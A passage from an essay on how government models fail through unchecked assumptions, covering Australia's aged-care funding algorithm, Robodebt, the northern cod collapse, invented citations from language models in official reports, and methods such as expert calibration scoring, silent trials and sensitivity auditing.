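The Australian Department of Health and Aged Care had trialled the questionnaire between April and July 2023. Its *Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) Live Trial Final Report* (2023) states that 22 organisations completed 22,002 assessments, 10% more than the target. Participation was voluntary, and the trial missed its targets for First Nations people, people from other cultural and language backgrounds, and hospital patients. The department warned that the results might not represent the older population. Assessors also reported problems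 with the questions. For example, a blind person cannot complete a test that involves drawing a clock, so the result misrepresents that person's abilities.

The trial recorded people's needs, but it could not record whether each funding level kept them safe and well, because Support at Home did not exist yet. Hindustan Times' *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening* explains that experts instead estimated how much support a person with given answers would require. The classification is a model trained on these estimates. It rests on the assumption that they match what people turn out to need, and there is no public evidence that anyone has tested this.

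Officials have often cited the 22,000 assessments in the algorithm's defence. A large sample can show accurately how many older people have trouble washing or remembering things, but if the experts underestimated the support that someone with dementia needs, more assessments would not correct their estimate.

Taylor Fry, a consulting firm, reviewed the trial data for the department and advised that it is prudent to run a new funding classification for a while before it affects funding. Its opinion took into account that a person might still make the final funding decision. The review's scope did not include whether the system would work well enough to remove that person, and the firm urged the department not to rely on its opinion alone. Rintoul reported in *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies* that officials later said they had not consulted anyone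 on the final algorithm.

### Removing the override

HelloCare (2025) reports that guidance from May 2025 still let assessors accept or adjust the tool's results. Five months later, the department told assessment organisations that assessors must accept the result for any ongoing home support. Assessors could depart from it only to recommend short-term programmes or residential care, and the department would monitor how often they used the override button. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that officials told a Senate inquiry the government had made this decision before its 2024–25 budget.

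Assessors can type notes about a person's circumstances, but the algorithm does not use them. Suppose a woman's daughter washes and feeds her every day but will move abroad next month. If the assessor ticks the box for a need that is being met, the answer is correct today, and the daughter's move is recorded only in a note that does not affect the funding. Senator David Pocock asked officials what assessors were for if they could not change the result. Julia Atkinson, an assistant secretary in the department, replied that the assessor decides to run the algorithm and confirms that the answers describe the person accurately.

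By late March 2026 about 800 people had asked for a review of their assessment. The department had finished 181 reviews and changed the decision in 24, or 13%. That figure is hard to interpret because, if reviewers had to apply the same classification rules, they could correct a wrong answer in the questionnaire but not a rule that gives too little money to people with a certain illness. SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) describes a family whose mother had a progressive neurological disease and faced a wait of ten to eleven months. Lynda Henderson, who had helped design the tool, said she felt "fury" at what the government had turned it into.

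The department's main defence is consistency. Greg Pugh, a senior official, told senators that under the old system people with similar needs received vastly different funding depending on where they lived and who assessed them. About 20% to 25% of packages approved in 2024–25 were at the highest level, but the share was as high as 60% in some jurisdictions. Some of this variation may reflect real differences in need, but a gap that large suggests a good deal of noise between assessors. An algorithm that always gives the same level for the same answers removes noise.

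Ministers also point to waste. Aged care minister Sam Rae has said that the old system misallocated A$4 billion, according to Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care*. Pugh described A$4 billion as money that had built up unspent in people's packages. People may leave money unspent because they do not need it or because they cannot find a provider. HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms* reports that Rae has blamed more recent underspending on a shortage of provider capacity.

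The department also says in its defence that the tool is "only as strong as the information entered into it". This is true of any formula, but it makes the department responsible for the quality of that information. Assessors conducted about 24% of the interviews by telephone. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, later found that the department had not checked whether all assessors had the required clinical qualifications, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* reports that Monique Ryan, an independent member of parliament, objected that the department was blaming assessors for wrong results.

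### What the Ombudsman found and did not test

The complaints led the Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, to open an investigation in April 2026. On 6 October, during the investigation, the department published information about how the classification algorithm works. Officials could have done this earlier, as shown by an October 2025 email in which one of them wrote that independent experts could scrutinise the algorithm because it was "not a black box model". But the legal rules contained only the algorithm's first two layers and left out the regression equations for the compounding factors. Without the full formula, outsiders could not check the algorithm, though a competent statistician could probably have followed it.

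In his 104-page report of 26 October 2026, Anderson found that the department had administered the system unreasonably and that, without more transparency, the tool was a "technological black box", according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). He welcomed the newly published rules but said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use them to reproduce a result. He also found that the trials and consultations the department had publicly cited concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* quotes him as saying that the department "did not, and may still not, understand" key parts of the legal framework it had created.

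Anderson made ten recommendations. The most contested would change the law so that the officials who sign off assessments could substitute their own decision if a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. He also called for clearer explanations of how to seek a review, stronger audits, and a full review of the legislation and the rules behind the algorithm. The department "noted" the override recommendation and pointed to a narrower way of escalating complex cases. A review route for exceptional circumstances should open in January 2027. In November 2026 a Senate committee also recommended a legal power to override results, one of its 19 recommendations on the programme.

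The Ombudsman did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct, or estimate how many people received the wrong level. The government has announced an independent review of the funding and priority algorithms, due to report in the first half of 2027. Until then, nobody can say whether the algorithm makes more mistakes than assessors do. Bail judges' overrides mostly made decisions worse, so restoring assessors' power to override the algorithm may not by itself improve the results.

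The department has meanwhile let assessors edit completed assessments. An expert quoted in The Medical Republic's *IAT 'fix' labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* said this creates inefficiencies and avoids deeper questions about the tool. Editing could also damage the records of outcomes that the department plans to use to refine the algorithm. If assessors who disagree with a result can change the answers but not the result, some will be tempted to adjust the answers until the level looks right.

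### Averaging a year's income

Anderson found that the department had not complied with two recommendations of the Robodebt Royal Commission. One called for ways to seek review, plain explanations and published algorithms, and the other called for a body to audit automated decisions. Robodebt was the popular name of a scheme Australia's benefits agency ran from 2015 to 2019. It compared the earnings people reported while on welfare with the income their employers reported to the tax office, and demanded money back if the two did not match.

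The tax office had annual income figures, but the law sets unemployment payments by the fortnight. Robodebt spread a person's income evenly over the period the employer had reported, often a whole year, and treated the average as what the person had actually earned each fortnight.

A simplified payment rule illustrates the error. Suppose the full payment is $500 a fortnight, and each dollar earned above $100 in a fortnight reduces it by 50 cents. A woman is unemployed for 13 fortnights and correctly receives the full payment. She then finds a job at $2,000 a fortnight, stops claiming, and earns $26,000 in the rest of the year. Averaged over the year's 26 fortnights, her income is $1,000 a fortnight.

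| For the 13 fortnights on benefit | What happened | What averaging assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight | $0 | $1,000 |
| Payment due per fortnight | $500 | $50 |
| Total due | $6,500 | $650 |
| Total paid | $6,500 | $6,500 |
| Debt | $0 | $5,850 |

She owes nothing, but the formula produces a debt of $5,850. The agency often added a 10% penalty, which would bring the demand to $6,435.

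Averaging does no harm when someone earns the same amount every fortnight, and it can work when earnings vary a little. For example, someone who stays on benefit all year and earns $300 and $700 in alternate fortnights should receive $400 and $200. That averages $300, which is also what the formula gives for their average income of $500. The large false debts arise when people earn nothing in some fortnights and too much to qualify in others. Many people who claim unemployment benefits have years like that, so the assumption failed for the group the agency applied it to.

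The agency had used averaging before, but its staff had usually contacted employers or looked for other evidence first. Robodebt removed most of that work and greatly increased the number of cases. The agency wrote to people and asked them to go online and confirm or correct their income, sometimes for jobs they had left years earlier. If they did not reply, or could no longer find their payslips, the agency used the average. It then demanded an exact sum, although it did not know what the person had earned in any single fortnight.

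Some recipients had been overpaid, and the government had a legitimate reason to compare the two sets of records. A mismatch was a good reason to ask someone a question, but the scheme treated it as proof of overpayment.

### Who knew that the debts were false

Lawyers in the government's social services department advised in late 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might not be consistent with the law. Catherine Holmes, the judge who led the Royal Commission, found that the 2015 cabinet proposal nevertheless stated that no change in the law was needed. Staff who handled the debts also saw the problem. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned the head of the agency in 2017 that it was taking money people did not owe.

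Several outside checks failed in the same period. When the Ombudsman investigated Robodebt in 2017, officials gave a misleading account of the legal advice. That March, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled that averaging could not by itself prove a debt. An appeal would have led to a more public hearing, but the government did not appeal and kept using the method in other cases. In 2018 a law firm concluded in draft advice that the scheme was unlawful, and the department never asked for a final version.

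Legal aid lawyers finally took cases to the Federal Court, where the government could not settle the matter so quietly. In November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts on averages alone. A few days later it conceded that a debt against Deanna Amato, based on averaged income, was not valid. A court later found that the government had raised A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts against about 433,000 people, of whom about 381,000 had paid about A$751 million. The government refunded that money, paid A$112 million in compensation, and agreed in 2025 to pay another A$475 million.

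Holmes reported in July 2023 and made 57 recommendations. She called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and heard evidence from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. The government had expected Robodebt and related measures to save about A$4.8 billion, but they cost A$971 million to run and saved only about A$406 million.

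The Royal Commission found few problems that were technically difficult to detect. A clerk with a year of one claimant's payslips could have shown in ten minutes that the averages were wrong, and lawyers in the social services department had identified the legal problem before the scheme started. The scheme lacked a person or body with the power to stop it, or at least to publish objections to it.

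### Counting cod by how easily trawlers caught them

An error in counting fish is much harder to find because there is no record like a payslip to check the count against. Northern cod live off Newfoundland and Labrador, in eastern Canada. In 1977 Canada extended its fishing zone to 200 nautical miles, which excluded most foreign trawlers. Its scientists began to advise ministers each year on how much cod the fleet could safely catch. The aim was to take roughly a fifth of the fishable stock a year, and officials expected the cod to recover and support much larger catches.

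The scientists worked backwards from catch records to estimate how many cod there had been. A group of cod that hatched in the same year must once have contained at least all the fish that boats later caught. For example, boats might catch 40, 30 and 20 fish from such a group in three successive years. Ignoring natural deaths, the group started with 100 fish if 10 are left at the end, or 150 if 60 are left. Only the catches were recorded, so the scientists had to estimate the number of survivors from other data.

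The estimate of survivors has its greatest effect on the latest year's figures, which matter most for next year's catch limit. If boats caught 20 fish and 10 survived, they took 67% of the stock. If 60 survived, they took 25%. An assessment that overestimates the survivors will therefore show a large stock and moderate fishing when the fleet is taking most of the remaining fish. Catch data from the following years correct the old figures, but only after ministers have used them.

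The scientists estimated recent cod numbers from research surveys and from trawlers' catch rates, the amount caught per hour of fishing. Using catch rates assumes that if the number of cod halves, an hour of trawling will bring in half as many. This would hold if the fish spread out evenly and the boats fished at random.

But cod gather in dense shoals, and trawler captains look for them with sonar. Suppose 1,000 tonnes of cod occupy 100 squares of sea, with 10 tonnes in each. If the stock falls to 500 tonnes and the fish gather in 50 squares, each occupied square still holds 10 tonnes, and a captain who can find those squares catches as much per hour as before. The fisheries scientists George Rose and David Kulka later found that the remaining northern cod packed together so densely that trawlers' catch rates even rose as the stock declined. Captains were also getting better equipment and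 more practice in finding fish, which raised catch rates further.

### What the inshore fishers saw

Fishers in small boats along the coast set traps and nets in fixed places and waited for cod to come inshore in summer, so they could not make up for a smaller stock by following the shoals. Their catches fell through much of the 1980s and the fish they caught got smaller, while officials still assessed the stock as growing.

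An association of inshore fishers commissioned a review from three biologists at Memorial University in Newfoundland, Derek Keats, Donald Steele and John Green. In 1986 they reported that government scientists had repeatedly overestimated the stock since 1977, and that the fleet was catching a much larger share of it than intended. They compared each year's original estimate with later estimates for the same year, which required no new data. A pattern of downward revisions was strong evidence that the latest estimate was also too high.

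The government's scientists had some reason for doubt. Inshore catches also depend on water temperature, because cod may stay offshore when the coastal water is cold, so a poor trap catch in one summer does not prove that the stock is shrinking. The 1986 research survey also produced an unusually high estimate, which could support the optimistic view if taken alone. It took another two years of surveys to show that the estimate was an outlier.

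Ministers and the industry received the assessment as agreed advice from a scientific committee, with a recommended catch in tonnes. A reader could not easily tell that the surveys and the trawlers' catch rates implied different stock sizes, or that the recommendation depended on how the scientists had combined the two sources. Fisheries scientists Jeffrey Hutchings, Carl Walters and Richard Haedrich argued in 1997 that the department's demand for consensus had hidden such disagreement from the public.

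In early 1989 the scientists sharply reduced their estimate of the stock. They advised that meeting the original target would require cutting the catch to about 125,000 tonnes that year, less than half the previous limit. The minister set the limit at 235,000 tonnes instead, because the deeper cut would have closed fish plants across Newfoundland. The government appointed a panel under Leslie Harris, the president of Memorial University, to examine what had gone wrong. In its 1990 report the panel concluded that scientists had been "lulled by false data signals" and were too confident in their predictions. It also criticised them for relying on short, unreliable data series.

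In July 1992 the government closed the fishery, and some 30,000 people lost their work. By common estimates, the spawning stock had fallen to around 1% of its size in the early 1960s. Researchers still argue about how much unusually cold water contributed to the collapse, although Hutchings and Ransom Myers concluded in 1994 that overfishing was the main cause. The model was only partly responsible, since ministers set catch limits well above the scientific advice after 1989. But the decade of optimistic estimates had encouraged companies to invest in boats and plants, which made the later cuts much harder to accept.

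In 2023 Canada's fisheries department adopted a revised assessment of the same cod stock, which used data going back to 1954 and lowered the threshold for calling the stock critically small. The cod moved out of the critical category although their numbers had barely changed for several years, and the government ended the moratorium in June 2024 with a limit of 18,000 tonnes. Using the longer record may well give a better threshold, but officials outside the department should know about this choice because the decision to reopen the fishery depended partly on it.

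### References to works that do not exist

Language models have introduced a simpler kind of unchecked error into government documents. The news outlet NOTUS found that at least seven studies cited in a White House commission's May 2025 report on children's health did not exist. The consulting firm Deloitte charged the Australian government about A$440,000 for a review of a computer system that penalises jobseekers. Christopher Rudge, a legal scholar at the University of Sydney, noticed that the review cited a book a colleague had never written. It also attributed an invented quotation to the court decision in Deanna Amato's Robodebt case. Deloitte disclosed that it had used a language model, corrected the report and repaid part of the fee.

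Later that year, journalists found at least 15 false citations in an education plan for Newfoundland and Labrador. In April 2026, South Africa's communications minister withdrew a draft national AI policy because its reference list included works that do not exist.

An invented fact can also affect a decision directly. In January 2026 the chief constable of West Midlands Police in England admitted that Microsoft's Copilot had produced a reference to a football match that never took place. The force had included the false reference in the intelligence behind a ban on Israeli fans at a match in Birmingham.

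Readers take a reference as a sign that somebody has looked at the evidence, so a false one makes a document seem more certain than it is. The missing check takes a clerk a minute or two per title, and in most of these cases somebody outside the government did it after publication. A false reference shows that nobody read the cited work before relying on it, which is a good reason to check the other claims in the document. It does not prove that a recommendation is wrong, and Deloitte kept its recommendations unchanged.

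### Why inquiries give no failure rate

Governments hold inquiries into models that have failed, or that people say have failed, but not into models that seem to work. The cases therefore cannot show what share of government models fail, or whether models fail more often than officials who work without them. They also leave out failures that nobody notices. Robodebt's victims received letters stating how much they supposedly owed, but a family wrongly scored as low-risk may never learn that the score existed.

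Inquiries can also make warning signs look more useful than they are. Suppose a government uses 100 models and 10 fail. Investigators examine the 10 failures and find that officials had ignored an expert's objection in 9 of them. If officials had also ignored an objection to 60 of the 90 models that worked, then only 9 of the 69 models with an ignored objection failed, or 13%, compared with 10% of all the models. To find out which kinds of objection predict failure, a government would have to examine a random sample of its models, including ones that nobody has complained about.

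## Methods for testing assumptions before a model is used

An agency can look for faulty assumptions before it relies on a model, not only in an inquiry after the model has failed. Researchers have checked two methods against real outcomes: scoring experts on questions with known answers, and running a model alongside current practice without acting on its results. The evidence for testing a decision under many different assumptions comes mostly from case studies. There are good arguments for sensitivity auditing and for comparing the judgements of different groups, but researchers have hardly tested either.

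### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

Many models need numbers that nobody has measured, and developers often get them from experts. The river county's ten officers could each estimate how many people a flood would strand in each district, but the developers would not know whose estimates deserve the most weight. In the late 1980s the mathematician Roger Cooke proposed testing the experts first. *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) describes his procedure, called the classical model.

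An analyst writes roughly ten calibration questions from the experts' field, choosing questions whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn but the experts don't know. For each of these questions, and for each question the agency wants answered, every expert gives three numbers: a low figure with a 5% chance that the truth lies below it, a middle figure, and a high figure with a 5% chance that the truth lies above it. The low and high figures form a 90% interval, so a well-calibrated expert's intervals should miss the true answer about one time in ten.

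If the questions are independent, the chance that such an expert misses at least k of ten answers is

Σ C(10, j) × 0.1^j × 0.9^(10−j), summed from j = k to j = 10

where C(10, j) is the number of ways to pick j questions out of ten.

| True values outside the intervals | Chance that a calibrated expert does at least this badly |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.002 |
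| 6 | 0.00015 |

A calibrated expert's intervals would contain 4 or fewer of the 10 true values in only about one in 7,000 tests, so bad luck is a poor explanation for such a result. Cooke's full accuracy score also counts how many true values fall above and below the expert's middle estimates, and this shows when the estimates are all too high.

The analyst multiplies the accuracy score by a score for informativeness, which is higher for narrower intervals. Suppose officer A scores 0.40 for accuracy and 1.2 for informativeness, officer B scores 0.12 and 1.0, and officer C scores 0.00015 and 3.0. The products are 0.48, 0.12 and 0.00045, so A gets 80% of the weight, B gets 20% and C gets almost none. In practice, C would probably get none, because the analyst drops everyone below a cut-off chosen to give the combined forecast the best possible score on the calibration questions.

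Most experts fail the accuracy test, even on questions about their own subjects. In 33 studies from 2006 to early 2015, Colson and Cooke found that 233 of 320 experts scored below 0.05, the usual threshold for rejecting a statistical hypothesis, and about a third scored below 0.0001. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the collection to 530 experts, and about three quarters failed. An agency could not have found the better performers by asking their colleagues. In six panels that Colson and Cooke cite, experts' rankings of one another matched experience and publications but not performance.

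The choice of questions may explain some of these failures. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, points out that the test treats the answers as independent. One panel estimated the number of terrorist attacks in 2016 in each of eight regions. If an unexpected worldwide surge pushed most of the true values above the experts' intervals, the test would count a single surprise several times. Calleo estimates that this panel's 21 questions carried about as much information as 11 independent ones.

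In 45 published studies, 75.1% of 453 experts failed the ordinary test. Even if dependence had halved the effective number of questions in every study, 52.5% would still have failed. Calleo estimated the dependence in only three of the studies, so the true figure is uncertain, but the widespread failure doesn't seem to be an artefact of the test.

### Do the weights work on new questions?

A weighting will naturally look good on the questions the analyst used to set it. Colson and Cooke's earlier article, *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, reports that performance weights beat equal weights on such questions in all but one of 33 studies. A fair test needs questions that the analyst did not use to set the weights. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked how well the method does on these, and Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*,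 reported more favourable results than Clemen had.

Clemen removed one calibration question at a time, used the rest to set the experts' weights, and predicted the missing answer with those weights. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies. Cooke split each study's questions in half and used each half to set weights for predicting the other. Performance weights then did better in 20 of 26 comparisons. Cooke's partial explanation is that removing a question an expert got badly wrong raises that expert's weight just before the expert has to predict that answer. With ten questions, this handicap could be large.

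In the largest comparison, Cooke and colleagues used about 80% of each study's questions to set performance weights, tested them on the rest, and repeated this for every possible split. Performance weights had the better combined score in 42 of 49 studies because they produced narrower intervals. On accuracy alone, equal weights averaged 0.54 and performance weights 0.43, while a perfectly calibrated source would average 0.50. An official who mainly fears confident mistakes could reasonably choose equal weights.

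Just asking experts for intervals also brings much of the benefit. In a study at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. Their median estimates averaged 533, and the true number was 200. Combining the experts' full probability distributions gave a median close to 200, with or without performance weights. Across 570 such predictions, combining distributions with equal weights cut the typical error by about 32% compared with averaging the medians. Performance weights cut the remaining error by about 12%.

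In Calleo's simulations, nearly all the weight went to one or two experts when the cut-off was used, and the forecasts were little or no better than equal weighting on new questions. Without the cut-off, performance weights reduced the error score by 13% to 19%.

The merits of performance weights are still disputed, as Hanea, McBride and colleagues note in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*. Clemen also asked whether the scoring rewards experts for stating their honest beliefs, and Cooke's mathematics guarantees this only over a large set of questions. *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015) objects that a critical evaluation by Bolger and Rowe did not use the public data on experts' performance. Much of the favourable evidence comes from Cooke and collaborators, although anyone can re-analyse their data.

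Even the fair comparisons use calibration questions, whose answers are already known, for both halves of the test. But agencies consult experts about quantities that nobody can yet observe, and an officer who estimates last winter's river levels well may estimate the effects of a cloudburst poorly. The method can at least show when every expert on a panel fails on the calibration questions, as happened in about a fifth of Colson and Cooke's studies.

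In *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, Zheng and Zhang (2026) applied a similar weighting to language models, using the logarithmic score. They combined seven models of mixed quality on a difficult multiple-choice test. Equal averaging got 83.8% of the answers right and weighting got 87.8%, but the best single model got 88.0%. Weighting therefore mainly kept the weaker models from lowering the panel's accuracy. Combining the models, with or without weighting, did reduce confident mistakes. The best single model was wrong with more than 70% confidence on 3.3% of the questions, compared with 1.8% for both combinations. Zheng and Zhang set the weights using questions from the same subjects of the same test, whereas a ministry seldom has questions with known answers that are so close to its own problem.

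### Running a model silently beside current practice

In a silent trial, an agency runs the model on real cases as they arrive but hides the output from the staff who decide the cases. It records the model's prediction, the staff's decision and what happened afterwards, then compares the three. Nobody's treatment changes, so a bad model does no harm during the trial.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a silent trial of a model that reads ultrasound scans of infants with swollen kidneys and predicts which of them have an obstruction. In development, the model gave a randomly chosen obstructed case a higher score than an unobstructed one 90% of the time. In the silent trial this fell to 50%, no better than chance. The new patients differed in age and in which kidney was affected, and the format of the images had changed. After the researchers dealt with these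 problems, the figure recovered to between 85% and 91% in two further sets of patients.

The developers had assumed that new scans would resemble the old ones, but a few months of real cases showed that they didn't. A silent trial can also reveal something every expert has overlooked, because the outcome doesn't depend on what the experts think. If all ten county officers have forgotten the dialysis clinic, the trial will show a large error for the Mill district when a minor flood strands the clinic's patients.

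A trial works only if somebody records the stranded patients. One that counted insurance claims would miss them, just as the score does. The trial run that consultants recommended for Australia's aged-care classification would also have needed to record how people fared at each funding level.

A silent trial can easily miss rare failures because its track record is short. It also doesn't test how staff will behave once they can see the output, so an agency still needs to watch for automation bias when it starts showing them the output.

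### Trying a decision under many assumptions

Planners often disagree so much about the future that no single forecast is useful. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), of the American research organisation RAND, proposed that analysts look for the assumptions under which a plan would fail instead of trying to predict what will happen. The field that developed around such methods is called decision-making under deep uncertainty.

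Analysts and the people affected first list the available options, what counts as failure, and everything they are unsure about. They then run each option through hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions, without deciding beforehand how likely each combination is. A computer searches the failed runs for conditions they have in common. Planners change the options to cope with those conditions, work out what the changes would cost, and run everything again.

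The US Bureau of Reclamation and seven states used this approach in a 2012 study of the Colorado River, which supplies nearly 40 million people. The analysts took 1,959 possible sequences of river flow from past records, tree rings and climate models. They combined these sequences with six water-demand scenarios and two sets of rules for running the reservoirs, which made 23,508 futures. One sign of failure was Lake Mead, the largest reservoir, falling below 1,000 feet above sea level.

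RAND found that this danger was concentrated in futures where the river's long-run flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year and its worst eight-year drought averaged less than 13 million. (An acre-foot is the volume of water that covers an acre to a depth of one foot.) The river's average flow since 2000 has been below both figures. Planners who disagreed about climate change could therefore agree that the reservoir would be at risk if existing conditions continued. In 2021 the government declared the first official shortage on the river.

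The main objection is that analysts still choose the range of assumptions. In the Colorado study, demand for water rose in all six scenarios, but in 2023 Arizona, California and Nevada took less water from the river than in any year since the early 1980s, partly because the federal government was paying users to save it. The study also ran all 23,508 futures through the same simulation of the river and its reservoirs, so a mistake in that simulation would have affected every result.

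There is some experimental evidence that the approach changes decisions. In *Testing the scenario hypothesis* (2017), Gong, Lempert and colleagues asked people to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery. People who saw results under several scenarios more often chose strategies that held up across the whole range of conditions than people who saw a forecast, apparently because they paid more attention to the worst cases. The experiment could not show that these choices would turn out better. A cautious strategy usually gives up some gains in good years, and whether that is worth it depends on how often bad years come.

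### Sensitivity auditing

Sensitivity analysis varies a model's inputs to see how much its output changes. The European Commission's *'Better regulation' toolbox* (2025) gives the example of an accident at a proposed chemical plant. Analysts run a model about a thousand times or more with different inputs and estimate with 95% confidence that the damage would cost between €2 billion and €20 billion. The stock of flammable material accounts for 38% of the variation, engineering details for 15%, and wind and other weather conditions for most of the rest. Planners then know to determine the stock more precisely first. But if the developers left polluted groundwater out of the model, none of the runs will account for it.

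Sensitivity auditing extends the questions to what the developers left out, why they built the model that way and who gains from it. Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues (2012) set it out in *What do I make of your Latinorum?*, a title taken from a character in an Italian novel who complains that a priest is using Latin to confuse him. Lo Piano, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2023), in *Sensitivity auditing*, give seven rules, which in plain words are:

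1. Check whether the mathematics is there to inform people or to impress them.
2. Hunt for assumptions, including those the developers have forgotten making.
3. Look for uncertainty that somebody has played down or exaggerated.
4. Find the assumptions that could overturn the result before a critic does.
5. Publish the model in a form that outsiders can understand and run.
6. Ask whether the model answers the right question, and who would lose from its answer.
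7. Vary all the uncertain inputs together, and discuss what that shows.

Testing inputs together matters because they can reinforce each other. Suppose a county expects 100 people to be stranded and 2% of them to die, for a total of 2 deaths, but these inputs could be as high as 300 people and 10%. Raising only the number stranded gives 6 deaths, and raising only the death rate gives 10. An analyst who changes one input at a time will report a worst case of 10 deaths, but changing both gives 30.

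Lo Piano and colleagues apply each rule in turn to PISA, the test of 15-year-olds' skills that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has used since 2000 to rank school systems. Under the first rule, they object to a European Commission document that converted higher scores into a definite gain in economic growth, as if one caused the other. When they look for assumptions, they find the belief that a single international standard can measure the skills pupils need everywhere, although countries may do well precisely because their curricula differ.

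Lo Piano and colleagues point out that the test's organisers report the sampling error in each country's score but not the effect of who took part. Some countries exceeded the test's own limit by excluding more than 5% of pupils, such as recent immigrants or those with special needs. Weaker pupils may also stay away. Researchers had asked the organisers, without success, to check how far the rankings depend on choices like these, and Lo Piano and colleagues say that outsiders lack the data to do it fully themselves. They suggest that an analyst who varied everything at once might honestly be able to say only that a country ranks somewhere between fifth and twentieth. They also criticise the test for treating education mainly as a means to economic growth.

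That range is only an illustration. The audit lists reasons to doubt the rankings but does not recalculate them, so an education minister still can't tell whether tenth place means anything. The OECD publishes pupils' answers and a range of possible ranks for each country, but these ranges mostly reflect sampling error.

In a Dutch case that Saltelli and colleagues describe, the national public health institute had estimated that overhead power lines cause 0.4 to 0.5 extra cases of childhood leukaemia a year, compared with a national total of about 110. De Jong and colleagues found 35 assumptions behind the figure and ranked them at a workshop that included the institute's experts. The assumptions with the most influence on the result also had the weakest support. The assumption that power lines cause leukaemia at all ranked highest. The ministry had asked the institute to assume this, but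 a reader who saw only "0.5 cases a year" would not have known.

Under the Commission's toolbox, officials who assess the effects of proposed EU laws should attempt a sensitivity analysis when they use a model. They may extend it to an audit if the framing of the problem needs a closer look or if stakeholders strongly disagree about what the problem is. An assumption that all stakeholders share would not cause such disagreement, so it might never prompt an audit.

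The published audits come largely from people who developed or support the method. These audits show that a checklist can produce a list of doubtful assumptions, but not that it finds more of them than an ordinary careful review. Researchers could test this cheaply by planting faults in a model, giving it to teams with and without the checklist, and counting the faults each team finds. *Mathematical models* also favours preregistration, in which modellers publish their plans before running the model. That would make it harder to adjust assumptions until the answer looks right, but it too is still only a proposal for most modelling.

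### Copying a different group

If developers must train a model on opinions, they can fit a second model to the opinions of people with a different background. The county could ask home-care nurses to rank the same past flood cases that the officers ranked, fit the same kind of formula to the nurses' rankings, and compare the two formulas' scores for all twenty districts. Fitting a formula removes much of the noise in the rankings, so a large gap in scores probably reflects a lasting difference between the groups rather than one person's inconsistent judgments.

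Suppose the officers' copy of the model ranks the Mill district ninth and the nurses' copy ranks it second, because nurses give more weight to residents who cannot leave unaided. The county then has a reason to find out what the nurses know. But if the county's data have no column for clinics, the nurses' copy cannot take the dialysis clinic into account, even if every nurse considered it. The developers should therefore also look for districts that the nurses rank much higher than their copy does.

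Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022) tested *Jury Learning*, a system that predicts how different people would judge whether an online comment is toxic. When practitioners chose a more diverse set of people for the system to imitate, 14% of its decisions changed. The choice of people therefore matters, but the experiment had no independent answer to show which group was right. Inshore fishers and government scientists disagreed about northern cod for years, and it took more surveys to settle whose view was more accurate.

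### Assumptions that everyone shares

Suppose the county uses all five methods, but each relies on a census that counts people where they sleep. The calibration questions concern past floods, which came at night. No daytime flood happens during the silent trial. The stress test varies the water depth and the number of residents, but it always starts from the census. The nurses visit people at home, so they also think of districts by who lives there. An auditor could ask where people are at noon, but nothing on the checklist would prompt that question. The county could then apply all five methods properly and still send no buses to a business district with 8,000 office workers in a daytime flood.

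Adding reviewers helps only if they miss problems for different reasons. If each of five reviewers has a 30% chance of noticing a problem, the chance that all of them miss it is 17% if they judge independently, but it can be as high as 70% if they share a blind spot. Saltelli and colleagues acknowledge that a badly framed problem can undermine auditing itself.

One example is Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where the US government planned to bury nuclear waste. The safety model had 286 sub-models, and its analysts assumed that between 0.02 and 1 millimetre of water seeped through the rock each year. Then researchers found a form of chlorine from atomic bomb tests at the depth of the planned store. This implied that water was travelling about 3 metres a year, 3,000 times the top of the range, probably through cracks in rock that the analysts had treated as uniform. Later studies disagreed about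 the chlorine measurements, but physical sampling had raised a doubt about the assumed range that running the model within that range could not have raised.

Mechanical checks can sometimes find errors that nobody suspects. Removing one country at a time exposed the faulty Uzbek figures behind the climate damage estimate. But this works only when the error shows up in the data, and a census that doesn't record daytime populations contains no odd figure to notice. The county can limit the harm from such gaps by holding back one of its five buses until the flood begins. The district ranked fifth by the score would have to wait, but the county could send that bus wherever people were stranded.

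## Rules that require someone to challenge the model

An agency that knows how to test a model may still not do it, because testing costs money and may embarrass a minister who has already announced the policy. Rules can make someone responsible for testing, and American bank regulators, the British government and the European Union have each written such rules. The rules differ in who has to check a model, how independent that person is, what the person may see, whether anyone can stop the model's use, and whether anyone compares its advice with what happened.

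### Effective challenge in American banks

Banks use models to decide who gets a loan and how much capital to hold against losses. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 11-7. Its central idea is "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and assumptions and get the model changed.

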